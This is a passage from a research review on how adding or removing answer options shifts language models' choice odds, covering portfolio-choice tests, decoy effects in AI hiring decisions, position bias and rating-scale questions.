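Long lists of unrelated labels moved Jev's odds against the right answer. This conflicts less with the Laya result than it seems to, because the shift appeared only in lists longer than those in the Laya test. Rajput and colleagues found an average shift of +0.06 nats with 4 options, +0.01 with 8, −0.04 with 16 and −0.15 with 32. The Laya measurements stop at 12 options. Over the range that both studies cover, Jev's shift was close to zero on average, while Laya's odds moved towards the right answer.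 Nobody has checked whether Laya's odds would move against the right answer in longer lists.

The added labels also differed between Jev and Laya. For Jev's long lists, the average direction is available only for unrelated labels, while Laya's added labels came from the same question or, in the pool of 24, from one other question about office messages. In Jev, adding a single label similar to B favoured A, but adding one similar to A did not favour B. If Laya has the same asymmetry, randomly chosen labels would favour A on balance, and the effect would build up as the list grew. Khan and colleagues did not control how similar the added labels were to A or B, so their data cannot confirm this.

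Another possible explanation is that longer lists sharpen Laya's scores, stretching every gap by the same factor. The size of the change would then depend on how A and B were chosen. The Jev study used the strongest wrong label as B and counted only close contests, while the Laya study used a random wrong label and counted every message, so most of its gaps were large. Stretching a gap of 3.6 nats by 19% gives 4.3, which is what happened to the released model on the HR question. The same stretch would add only 0.12 nats to a gap of 0.65, which is about the average in Jev's close contests. There is a hint of sharpening in Jev too, since adding an unrelated or random label moved the odds towards A only where Jev already favoured A. Laya's stored results could be used to check whether the largest gaps grew the most, but the paper gives only averages. Both Laya models also belong to one family,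 so the direction of the change may be specific to that family.

Whatever determines its direction, the shift probably arises because the options can influence one another's scores. Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Prism-1* that a model's odds hold in every list only if each option's score depends on the text, the question and that option alone. They built such a model from Gemma 4 12B, an open language model, and then let the options influence one another's scores without changing anything else. Adding an irrelevant option then changed which of the original options won on 3.5% of questions, up from zero, and accuracy fell by 5.2 points.

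Khan and colleagues trained a version of Laya that processes each option without access to the others. It got 92.2% of tickets right with twelve options, compared with 92.7% for the ordinary fine-tune. They did not measure its odds in the nested lists, which would have been the most direct test of this explanation.

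## Twelve models choosing portfolios with a dominated third asset

In the tests of Jev and Laya, every text had one right label. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve general-purpose language models to choose between two investments, a question with no right answer. They then added a third investment that was plainly worse than both and measured whether the odds between the first two changed. The odds changed in all twelve models, but by very different amounts.

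### Two portfolios, then three

Each prompt asks the model to choose a financial portfolio for the year. It describes each portfolio only by its expected return and its standard deviation, which measures how widely the returns vary. It ends with "I choose Option", and the model completes the sentence with a single token, such as A or B. Here is a made-up example using the kind of numbers in the study:

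| Portfolio | Expected return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 15% |
| B | 12% | 25% |
| C | 5% | 30% |

B offers a higher return than A for more risk, so the choice between them depends on how much risk one is willing to take. C has a lower return and more risk than either, so it is *dominated* by both, unlike a decoy placed to favour one of them. If IIA holds, the odds of A to B are the same whether or not C is on the list.

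Seven of the models are open-weight, like Laya. Buchanan and Foster read these models' logits for the answer labels, so a single run gave the exact log-odds. The other five are closed. Google's service returns the log-probability of the first token, so one query per question was enough for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The OpenAI and Anthropic services do not, so the researchers asked the two GPT and two Claude models each three-option question 50 times and counted the answers.

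Language models often favour whichever option comes first, or a particular label. The researchers therefore presented every pair twice, swapping the portfolios the second time, and took half the difference between the two log-odds for the first position. Suppose a model prefers A to B by 1 nat and the first position to the second by 2 nats. The log-odds for the first position are then 3 nats when A is first and 1 nat when B is first. Half the difference is 1 nat, the model's preference for A over B. The researchers corrected the three-option lists in a similar way.

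### How far the odds move

Let D be the log-odds of A to B without C, minus the log-odds with C. Buchanan and Foster turn it into a score between 0 and 1:

IIA index = 2/(1 + exp(|D|))

If the odds do not change, the score is 1. If they double or halve, it is 0.67, and a shift of 3 nats gives 0.09. The published scores are averages over many questions, so converting them back into nats with |D| = ln(2/score − 1) is only approximate. For example, if the shift is 0 on one question and 4 nats on another, the scores are 1 and 0.04. Their average of 0.52 converts to about 1 nat, but the average shift is 2 nats. The converted figure is too low whenever shifts vary between questions.

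| Model | IIA index | Approximate shift in nats | Transitivity | Reflexivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 0.16 | 0.994 | 0.836 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.824 | 0.36 | 0.994 | 0.088 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.802 | 0.40 | 0.987 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.763 | 0.48 | 1.000 | 0.269 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.644 | 0.75 | 0.957 | 0.014 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.586 | 0.88 | 1.000 | 0.008 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.503 | 1.1 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
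| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.498 | 1.1 | 0.857 | 0.072 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 1.6 | 0.986 | 0.797 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.322 | 1.7 | 0.983 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | 0.301 | 1.7 | 1.000 | 0.009 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 2.7 | 0.968 | 0.000 |

A shift of 0.16 nats multiplies or divides the odds by about 1.2, and a shift of 2.7 nats by about 15. The index uses the absolute value of D, so it does not show whether adding C tended to shift the odds toward the safer portfolio or the riskier one.

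Sampling noise probably lowers the GPT and Claude scores. Suppose a model's true odds are the same with and without C, and it answers each version 50 times. Chance alone would lower its average score from 1 to about 0.85 if the odds were even, and to roughly 0.7 if they were 19 to 1. Mirrored presentations reduce the problem but do not remove it. Gemini has the highest score of the five closed models, but it is also the only one without this noise, so its odds may not be the most stable.

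The open-weight scores have no sampling noise, but they depend on the wording of the prompt. With two other wordings, Qwen 3 14B scored 0.45 and 0.48 instead of 0.32. Gemma 4 came last with all three wordings, scoring 0.12, 0.28 and 0.26. The mention of two options in the prompt also has to change when a third portfolio is added, and this change in wording may account for some of the shift, as it may in the test of Jev.

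### Stable rankings, unstable strengths

The models did far better on tests of whether they rank portfolios consistently. *Monotonicity* requires that when one portfolio has both a higher return and less risk, the model gives it the higher probability. All twelve models did this every time. *Transitivity* requires that, in separate questions, a model that chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C. Eleven models scored at least 0.957, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857.

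Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking of the portfolios is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences is not, and that this instability shows only when the model is close to indifferent. The example above shows how this could happen. According to the formula they fitted to Gemma 4's answers, the model should prefer B to A by about 2.7 nats, or 16 to 1. A shift of about 2.7 nats could bring the odds to about even or raise them to about 240 to 1. In the second case, B would remain the top choice, so someone who saw only that choice would not notice the shift.

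However, the scores exaggerate the contrast. Monotonicity and transitivity depend only on which portfolio is ahead. If the odds fall from 50:1 to 7:1, the ranking stays the same, but the IIA index is only 0.25. The two ranking tests also use lists of two portfolios, so they cannot show whether adding C changes the ranking of A and B. Buchanan and Foster do not report how often it does, though someone who lets a model pick investments would most want to know this.

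### Is position bias the cause?

In the *reflexivity* test, A and B are the same portfolio, so each label should get half the probability. The score uses the same formula as the IIA index, with the log-odds between the two labels in place of D. Seven of the twelve models scored below 0.02. Qwen 3 8B's score of 0.014 corresponds to log-odds of about 5 nats, or odds of about 140 to 1 between identical portfolios.

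Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless, because the investor gets the same portfolio either way. But their appendix shows that position also determines some choices between different portfolios in the open-weight models. They presented each pair in both orders and counted how often a model chose the same position both times, and so switched portfolios. This never happened when one portfolio dominated the other. It happened in 14% of pairs that traded return against risk, and in 42% of pairs that they had matched to be about equally attractive to the model.

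They also suggest that sensitivity to position makes the odds fragile when the list grows, but the rank correlation between the position bias and IIA scores is only about 0.4 across all twelve models. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 14B fit this explanation, with severe position bias and very low IIA scores. Ministral 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite do not, because they have severe position bias and two of the three highest IIA scores. Gemma 2 does not fit either, with little position bias and one of the lowest IIA scores.

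The results for different wordings are stronger evidence against this explanation, because they compare each model with itself. Putting the portfolios in a compact table-like format raised Ministral's reflexivity score from 0.09 to 0.72, but its IIA score only from 0.82 to 0.86. A third wording lowered Gemma 2's reflexivity score from 0.80 to 0.17, while its IIA score only went from 0.33 to 0.35. If position bias were the main cause of the shifts, such large changes in it should have affected the IIA scores more.

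The correction for position is another reason for doubt, since it removes any constant advantage of the first position before D is calculated. Position could still matter if, for example, adding C changed how much A's position affected the model's preference for it.

### Strong preferences lower the score

A model with larger logits tends to get a lower IIA score. To see why, it helps to look at how Buchanan and Foster describe the models' preferences. They give each portfolio a utility:

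V = μ − βR, with R = σ² + μ²

Here μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures how much the model dislikes risk. They then assume that the logits of A and B differ by κ times the difference in utility. κ is therefore the change in the log-odds, in nats, when one portfolio's utility rises by one unit, which is roughly the value of one percentage point of expected return.

In Gemma 4, κ is 1.482, so one unit of utility multiplies the odds by 4.4. In Llama 3.1 8B, κ is 0.039 and one unit multiplies the odds by only 1.04, so Llama hardly distinguishes between portfolios that Gemma 4 distinguishes sharply. A model that always gave A and B equal probability would still get a perfect IIA score.

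In Buchanan and Foster's formula, D at temperature 1 equals κ times the change in the utility difference between A and B. They do not report that change, but dividing each shift in nats by κ gives an estimate of it.

| Open-weight model | Scale κ | IIA index | Approximate shift in nats | Shift in units of utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.482 | 0.122 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.632 | 0.322 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
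| Qwen 3 8B | 0.311 | 0.644 | 0.75 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 | 0.327 | 1.6 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.162 | 0.763 | 0.48 | 3.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.824 | 0.36 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.920 | 0.16 | 4.2 |

Down the table, κ falls and the IIA index rises, except for Gemma 2. The order is almost reversed in units of utility, with Gemma 4 moving from last to first and Llama 3.1 8B from first to second-last. For Llama, adding C had about the same effect as changing the expected return of A or B by four percentage points. The effect looks small in nats only because a four-point change in return also has little effect on Llama's answers.

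These estimates are rough because converting an average score understates the shift, probably most for models with large shifts. Gemma 4's true figure could therefore be well above 1.8. The estimates of κ also depend on which pairs of portfolios the researchers used. With randomly drawn pairs, the shifts in units of utility are smaller, but the seven models stay in the same order. Still, it seems safe to conclude that the IIA index cannot be used to rank the models by how much C changes the difference in utility between A and B.

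Temperature also scales every log-odds, so raising it from 1 to 2 would increase Gemma 4's score from 0.12 to about 0.4 without changing the model.

The five closed models do not follow the pattern. Gemini has the largest κ among them, 1.044, and also the highest IIA index. Its shift is only about 0.4 units of utility, so strong preferences do not always lead to a low score.

### Training the shift away

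In a more controlled test, Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned three copies of Llama 3.1 8B to be nearly neutral towards risk, each with a different target for κ. The IIA index was 0.948 with κ at 1, 0.857 with κ at 2 and 0.496 with κ at 4. If scale alone explained the decline, the index would have been about 0.90 with κ at 2 and 0.80 with κ at 4. The copies with stronger preferences therefore had larger shifts even in units of utility, and the researchers suggest that these copies were more sensitive to the details of each option.

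The fine-tuning was meant to give the model a chosen attitude to risk. An early version of the training aimed mainly at the right log-odds between pairs of portfolios. The final version added several penalties, one of which directly trains the model to keep its odds between A and B stable when a dominated portfolio C is added. It penalizes the difference between the log-odds of A to B with C on the list, averaged over all six orders of the three portfolios, and the model's own log-odds for A and B alone.

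| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Scale κ | IIA index | Shift in units of utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.039 | 0.920 | 4.2 |
| Nearly risk-neutral, early training | 0.733 | 0.355 | 2.1 |
| Nearly risk-neutral, final training | 1.001 | 0.948 | 0.1 |
| Risk-averse, early training | 0.660 | 0.587 | 1.3 |
| Risk-averse, final training | 0.719 | 0.800 | 0.6 |

By the IIA index, the early training made the odds less stable, and the final training made them slightly more stable than in the original model in one case and less stable in the other. Measured in units of utility, the odds were more stable in every fine-tuned version than in the original, and by far the most stable in the final versions. The risk-averse pair gives the fairer comparison of the two methods, because the final nearly risk-neutral model also had more training data and more passes through it. The researchers tested all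 the models on portfolio lists that were not in the training data, but they did not check whether the stability carried over to other kinds of choice.

### A test of preference

These odds express preferences rather than beliefs, so reverse Bayesianism does not directly apply to them. The prompt states each portfolio's return and risk, so the model has nothing to estimate, and two models can disagree about A and B without either being mistaken. All twelve models were risk-averse, but β varied by a factor of nearly four.

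Only a reliable reversal of preference between A and B when C is added would be evidence against Karni and Vierø's axiom of invariant risk preferences, and the IIA index cannot detect such a reversal.

A model with inconsistent preferences may not be equally inconsistent in its beliefs. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave older models from four companies classic psychology questions about both. Larger or more advanced models gave more human-like answers to the preference questions, including human biases, but more rational answers to the belief questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten belief questions correctly, compared with two for the older Gemini 1.0 Pro.

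The same portfolios could also test a model's beliefs. The prompt could say that one of the listed portfolios, picked at random, lost 20% last year, and ask which one it was. If returns are normally distributed, the odds of A to B in the example are about 2 to 3. When C is added, it becomes the most likely answer, with a probability of about 0.45, but the odds of A to B should still be about 2 to 3.

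### Models that reason before they answer

Buchanan and Foster chose models that answer without a reasoning stage and limited each answer to one token. They describe the result as a model's default preference before reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning first, and the odds might be more stable if that reasoning establishes that C is irrelevant.

In a small experiment, the researchers asked four of the open-weight models to explain their thinking before choosing, but they did not run the third-portfolio test this way. The size of the position bias and the scale κ increased in all four models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the size of the bias rose from 0.17 to 2.6 nats and κ rose from 0.039 to 0.182. The increase in κ would lower Llama's IIA index from 0.92 to about 0.64 if the shift in units of utility stayed the same.

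Other studies of reasoning models give mixed results about consistency in general. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) studied how 20 language models choose between risky prospects. They found that the reasoning models were insensitive to the order of the options and to whether the prompt described outcomes as gains or losses, while the conversational models were sensitive to both. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was a key difference. The reasoning models' insensitivity to order conflicts with the larger position bias that Buchanan and Foster found, perhaps because asking an ordinary model to explain itself differs from training it to reason.

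Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, also found that models with reasoning switched on complied better with the standard axioms of rational choice. One of those axioms, "independence", requires a preference between two options to hold when a third lottery is mixed into both. For example, a model that prefers $30 to $20 should also prefer a 67% chance of $30 to a 67% chance of $20 when both come with a 33% chance of $10. The model still chooses between two options, whereas IIA is about adding a third.

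Reasoning does not remove every effect of context. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) varied whether a cue in the prompt suggested buying for pleasure or for practical use, and measured how often models chose a premium product. Reasoning did not reduce the cue's effect in any of four Qwen 3 models, and it increased the effect in the 8B and 14B versions. Preferences can also depend on how the question is asked. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two other recent models, each at its lowest and highest reasoning settings. The models tended to choose the gamble with the better chance of winning but put a higher price on the one with the bigger prize.

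None of these studies adds an option and measures the odds between the others. This would be hard to measure in a reasoning model, because reasoning tends to make choices more extreme. Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched almost completely from the safe option to the gamble as soon as the gamble had the higher expected value. If a model picks A in all 50 samples both with and without C, an experimenter can't tell whether adding C moved the odds from 200:1 to 2,000:1. The experimenter would need pairs of portfolios that the model picks about equally often, or far more samples.

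## Job candidates and decoys

The third portfolio in Buchanan and Foster's test was worse than both of the others, so it gave no obvious reason to favour one of them. A classic decoy is worse than only one of the original options, and adding it tends to make people choose the option that beats it. Researchers have looked for the same pattern in language models since 2023.

### Attraction, compromise and phantom decoys

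Suppose a hospital is hiring a nurse and gives equal weight to experience in clinical decision-making and experience in patient care. A and B are the original candidates, and C joins them.

| Attraction effect | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 years | 6 years |
| B | 6 years | 3 years |
| C | 2 years | 5 years |

C has less of both kinds of experience than A, but more patient care than B. Hardly anyone should pick C, but adding it tends to draw people to A. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, demonstrated this *attraction effect* with 153 business students, who chose between products such as cars, beers and television sets. For example, 44% chose a particular car without a decoy, and 66% chose it with a decoy that was worse than that car. The effect was much smaller when 93 of the students chose again two weeks later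 without the decoys. They chose the target, the option that beats the decoy, 56% of the time with decoys and 53% without. Many of them may simply have repeated their earlier answers.

| Compromise effect | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 years | 6 years |
| B | 6 years | 3 years |
| C | 1 year | 8 years |

Here C makes A the middle option but is not worse than A. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, found that products tend to gain share when they become the middle option. He argues that people who are unsure what they want choose the option they can best justify. A compromise is easy to defend when it is unclear which attribute matters more. A candidate that beats another on every count is also easy to defend, which would explain the attraction effect. Both effects tended to be stronger in people who expected to justify their choices to others.

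| Phantom decoy | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 years | 6 years |
| B | 6 years | 3 years |
| C (no work permit) | 4 years | 7 years |

This time C is better than A on both counts, but the hospital cannot hire C. People still tend to choose A more often when such a *phantom* is on the list.

In all three cases the odds move towards A, the candidate most like C. Rajput and colleagues found the similarity effect in Jev instead of attraction. The similarity effect moves the odds away from the option most like C.

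### Regularity

Suppose people choose A and B equally often before C appears. The table shows three things that could happen next.

| | A | B | C | Odds of A to B | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | 1 to 1 | – |
| Odds hold | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| Attraction | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 1.58 to 1 | +0.46 |
| Compromise | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.5 to 1 | +0.41 |

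The attraction row breaks both the ratio rule and a weaker rule called *regularity*, under which adding an option cannot raise the probability of an old one. A's share rose from 0.50 to 0.60.

If the odds between all the old options hold, each keeps the same fraction of its original probability, so none can gain and regularity holds too. But regularity can also hold when the odds change. In the compromise row, A and B both lose share, and B loses proportionally more, so the odds move by 0.41 nats. Simonson predicted only that the middle option would gain relative to the other old option, since adding C might still reduce the middle option's total share.

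Regularity is so weak that both Luce's rule and Tversky's elimination by aspects satisfy it. Huber and colleagues note that, as late as 1977, Luce called it the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had disproved.

Breaking regularity rules out any account in which C merely takes share from A and B. In the attraction row, B loses 0.12, but only 0.02 goes to C. The other 0.10 goes to A, so some people who would have chosen B now choose A. Economists often use *random utility models*, in which a person's ranking of the options is drawn at random on each occasion and the person picks the top one. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) points out that these models satisfy regularity and so cannot produce the attraction effect. In these models, adding C changes the choice only when C ranks first. To explain the attraction row, a theory has to let C change how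 people compare A with B.

Regularity should also hold for beliefs about rival hypotheses, unless the discovery of C comes with evidence for A.

A language model can break regularity because it recomputes its scores for every list. *Consideration Circuits* (2026) builds a very small system that breaks regularity by combining two softmaxes. The system almost exactly reproduces an example in which a decoy raises the target's share from 50% to 60%. But the system has six adjustable numbers and only three independent probabilities to match, so the fit shows that the mechanism is possible, not that people or language models use it.

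### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as recruiters

In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) ran the classic decoy experiment on two OpenAI models that are now well out of date. They told the model to act as an experienced and fair recruiter, named two equally important qualifications and asked it to choose one candidate.

Four of the six jobs (full-stack developer, welder, house cleaner and nurse) required two kinds of experience, measured in years. The other two (mechanical engineer and social psychologist) required a degree and one kind of experience.

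| Candidate | Four jobs: years of each kind of experience | Two jobs: degree and years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 and 6 | PhD and 3 |
| Competitor | 6 and 3 | Bachelor and 6 |
| Decoy | 2 and 5 | Master and 2 |

The researchers compared the target's probability with and without the decoy, so any increase with the decoy breaks regularity. They averaged over all six orders of the candidates. They read GPT-3.5's probabilities for the answer letters directly, and for GPT-4 they sampled 100 answers per order, or 600 in total.

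The decoy raised the target's probability for all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and for five of the six with GPT-4, which showed no significant change for mechanical engineer. The average effect was larger in GPT-4. Without the decoy, the target's probability was usually close to 0.5, as the researchers intended.

Averaging over list orders can hide large reversals. When GPT-4 chose a nurse from a list in the order decoy, competitor, target, it picked the target almost every time, but it almost never did so once the decoy was removed. This looks like the reliable reversal of preference that portfolio odds could not reveal, but it may be partly due to position, because removing the decoy also moved the competitor to the top of the list.

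### Where the decoy has to be

Valkanova and Yordanov also tried every possible position for the decoy, from 1 to 8 years of experience and from a certificate to a postdoc. Any decoy that was better than the target or the competitor lacked a work permit, which made it a phantom.

In the resulting maps, a decoy that was worse than only one of the two candidates generally helped that candidate. Phantoms had a less consistent effect. When both qualifications were measured in years, the decoy effect was strongest for decoys worse than the target on both. When one was a degree, it was strongest for decoys with the same degree as the target.

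This may explain the result for the mechanical engineer. The original decoy had a master's degree and the target had a PhD. When the decoy also had a PhD, GPT-4 showed a significant attraction effect. A search through dozens of positions will sometimes find an effect by chance, but the same pattern appeared in the other job that required a degree.

Decoys worse than both candidates had little influence on average. This is compatible with Buchanan and Foster's finding that a portfolio worse than both others shifted the odds in every model. They measured the size of each shift regardless of direction, whereas the hiring maps show average changes, in which opposite shifts cancel out.

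GPT-4 responded to a wider range of decoys than GPT-3.5, and its responses varied more in size. It also showed stronger signs of the compromise effect, for example when the added candidate had 1 and 8 years of experience, or a postdoc and 2 years. When the new candidate was the most balanced of the three, the target's share fell sharply. This fall alone does not violate IIA, because a good new candidate should take share from both of the others.

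### The decoy's gender, and attempts to remove the effect

In another test, the researchers gave the target and the competitor opposite genders by writing "his" or "her", and varied the gender of the decoy. With GPT-3.5, the decoy helped the target more when the two had the same gender. The difference was significant for both female (t = 4.89) and male (t = −4.69) targets. A male target almost always gained from a decoy of either gender, but a male decoy made a female target less likely to get the job in two of the six occupations.

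GPT-4 showed no significant difference on average (t = −0.17 and −0.46). The decoy's gender made no difference in three of the jobs. In the other three, the decoy worked better when it shared the target's gender and that gender was typical for the job.

The researchers then added a long warning to the prompt that explained decoys and phantoms, gave an example and advised the model to compare candidates in pairs and ignore any that were worse on every relevant qualification. The warning did not significantly reduce the average effect in either model (t = 1.42 for GPT-3.5 and 0.69 for GPT-4). With GPT-4, it reduced or reversed the effect for the house cleaner and the social psychologist but slightly increased it for the other jobs. Four descriptions of the recruiter's role, from "You are an expert recruiter" to a full paragraph about fairness, also made no significant difference.

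These null results are weak evidence that nothing changed. Each t-test compares averages for only six jobs, so t has to exceed about 4 to be significant at the 1% level the researchers used. Even if a warning removed a good part of the effect in most jobs, t could easily stay below that.

### Later tests, with mixed results

In *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation*, He and Liu (2025) tested slightly newer models. They measured how a decoy changed the share of scenarios in which a model chose the target. They also told the models to adopt one of five personality traits, such as extraversion or conscientiousness.

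| Model | Change in target's share, no personality (points) | Lowest with a personality | Highest with a personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +3.6 | +5.2 (extraversion) | +22.8 (conscientiousness) |
| GPT-4o mini | −38.5 | −20.1 (conscientiousness) | −6.6 (agreeableness) |
| Llama 3 70B | +12.8 | −14.7 (neuroticism) | +13.2 (extraversion) |
| Llama 3 8B | +10.3 | +2.1 (neuroticism) | +24.9 (extraversion) |

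When the prompt didn't ask for a personality, the decoy had almost no effect on GPT-4o and a large effect in the wrong direction on GPT-4o mini. Asking for a personality could change the result by more than the decoy did.

However, many of the decoys may not have been decoys. In the study's smartphone template, phone A costs $800 or $900 and has a 3,000 or 4,000 mAh battery. The decoy has the same camera and memory, but costs $600, $850 or $1,000 and has a 2,500 or 3,500 mAh battery. If the researchers used every combination, the decoy cost more than A and had a smaller battery in only 9 of 24. In three others it was cheaper and had a bigger battery, so a sensible buyer would switch to it. The template also labels the phone "Decoy". Smartphones were only one of several scenario types, but these flaws could account for some of the negative result in GPT-4o mini. *A Study of Cognitive Biases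 in Large Language Models in Decision-Making Scenarios* (Goel, 2026), a small study in a student journal, reports a decoy effect in the same model.

Two other studies suggest that language models show human-like effects. In *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025) found similarity, attraction and compromise effects in several GPT models, as well as *repulsion*, in which a decoy makes the target less likely to be chosen. Context also affected the models' answers when they gave suggestions or listed pros and cons instead of choosing. In *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, Liu and He (2024) asked people and language models to judge the credibility of medical information, which is closer to a question of belief. They found that decoy effects were more widespread in the models than in people.

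*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports the clearest null result. It compared 501 people with 501 "digital twins", language models set up to answer as those particular people. Everyone chose between two printers, two televisions or two phone plans, with or without a third option. The researchers wrote the questions for the study, so the twins could not have seen them in training.

| | People | Digital twins |
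|---|---|---|
| Attraction (coefficient) | +0.18 (p = 0.01) | −0.24 (p = 0.10) |
| Compromise (coefficient) | +0.06 (p = 0.38) | −0.54 (p < 0.001) |

People showed the attraction effect, but the twins did not. The 95% interval for the twins' attraction effect runs from about −0.51 to +0.03, which excludes an effect as large as the one in people. People as a whole showed no compromise effect, although those who took longer to answer did. The twins showed a reversed compromise effect.

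But the twins also chose the target far more often overall, with odds about 17 times as high as people's (a difference of 2.84 in log-odds). According to *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025), the attraction effect can disappear in people when they strongly prefer one of the original options. It can also disappear when they do not notice that the decoy is worse, or when they particularly like or dislike the decoy. One experiment with real films met all the usual conditions and still found no effect, so null results also occur in people.

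The main studies of shopping agents did not measure decoy effects. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) ran over 80,000 trials with 17 models choosing between pairs of products. Ratings, prices and nudges affected the models much more than they affected people, but the trials could not test decoys, which require a third option. In *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, Cherep et al. (2026) tested defaults, suggestions, highlighting and nudges optimised for people. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates a market in which a decoy adds 0.4 to the target's utility, which would turn even odds into about 60 to 40. The study assumes this effect based on a 2023 experiment and does not measure it.

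As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a decoy test of a reasoning model or of the latest frontier models. Simonson's theory suggests that writing out reasons could strengthen the attraction effect, because "A beats C on everything" is an easy reason to give. But a model that reasons well could discard C at the start and then compare A with B. Switching reasoning on and off in the same model could show which happens.

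### Can a decoy be informative?

A decoy could give a sensible reader a reason to change their mind. If a shop sells a television with a quality score of 70 and a cheaper one with a score of 50, a buyer who doesn't know the scale can't tell whether 20 points is a lot. A third set with a score of 40 shows that scores vary more widely, so the 20-point gap may seem less important and the cheaper set more appealing.

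People may also learn from the list what others want. Huber and colleagues suggest that shoppers may assume the decoy is popular and conclude that others value what it has in common with the target. *Antecedents of the Attraction Effect* (Mishra, Umesh and Stem, 1993) tested this explanation with beer, cars and television sets and found support for it. In the example above, the shift in odds from 1:1 to 1.58:1 would be justified if whoever wrote the list was 1.58 times as likely to include C when A was the better choice as when B was.

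Information probably doesn't fully explain the effect in people. Simonson cites research in which explaining what the attribute values meant weakened the effect but did not remove it. The effect also appeared when people chose between gambles that they played for real money. Everyone knew what the prizes and probabilities meant, so they could learn little from seeing a worse gamble on the list.

In the hiring prompts, adding candidate C can convey even less information. The prompts state that the two qualifications are equally important, and years of experience need no explanation. For the nurse job, A and B each have nine years in total and C has seven, so by that measure C is worse than both and gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

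A recruiter could still treat C as a sample of the other applicants and compare everyone by rank. Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026) analyse such a rule in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*. The rule gives each option credit for its rank on every attribute, and they prove that it can produce the attraction effect but not the compromise effect. The three nurse examples show why.

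| Added candidate (years) | A's ranks | B's ranks | Favoured by average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy (2 and 5) | 2nd and 1st | 1st and 3rd | A |
| Compromise (1 and 8) | 2nd and 2nd | 1st and 3rd | Neither |
| Phantom (4 and 7) | 3rd and 2nd | 1st and 3rd | B |

GPT-4 showed signs of all three effects, so comparing ranks cannot fully explain its choices. The influence of the decoy's gender on GPT-3.5 is also hard to defend as an inference about qualifications.

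An experimenter could remove most of the information, as in the fever example, by describing the whole applicant pool in both versions of the prompt and saying that C was picked from it at random. If the odds still moved towards A, the model would be reacting to the comparison itself.

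## Rating scales and stated probabilities when the answer list changes

Removing an option tests the odds as well as adding one does. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis, describes a case that came up while turning the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's values, into a test for language models. One question asks how important family is in the respondent's life. Dropping the answer "not at all important" changed the probabilities of the other answers roughly like this:

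| Answer | Full scale | Without "not at all important" |
|---|---|---|
| Very important | 84% | 75% |
| Not very important | 7% | 15% |
| Odds of the first to the second | 12 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

The shift is −0.88 nats, more than four times the typical shift when Rajput and colleagues added an unrelated label to Jev's list. Adding "not at all important" also raises "very important" from 75% to 84%, which breaks regularity as well as the ratio rule.

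Johnson may not have measured all of these figures. The thesis says that models "repeatedly violated" IIA, but only that a model "might assign" these percentages, and it does not name the model. Johnson does report elsewhere that PaLM-62b, a Google model from 2022, gave "very important" a probability of 84%. The 75% and 15% could come from the same model or be a made-up illustration. The thesis is therefore evidence that the odds moved, but not of how far. Google has since retired the versions Johnson used, so nobody can repeat the test exactly.

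Johnson scored each answer separately as a continuation of the question, then rescaled the scores to sum to one. If the prompt contained only the question, dropping an answer could not have changed the odds between the others. Since the odds did change, either the prompt also listed the answers or a later step depended on the list. That step may have been the division of each answer's score by its baseline probability, which corrected for the models' tendency to favor phrases like "very important". The baselines cancel out of the shift in odds if they were the same for both lists, but they might not if they were measured again for the shorter list.

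### Why a scale is a special case

Each answer on a rating scale takes part of its meaning from its neighbours, unlike separate hypotheses such as a flat battery and an empty tank. On the full scale, "not very important" excludes people to whom family does not matter at all, but if "not at all important" is removed, it has to cover them too. A sensible respondent would then move the probability of "not at all important" to "not very important", so the odds between that answer and the others should change.

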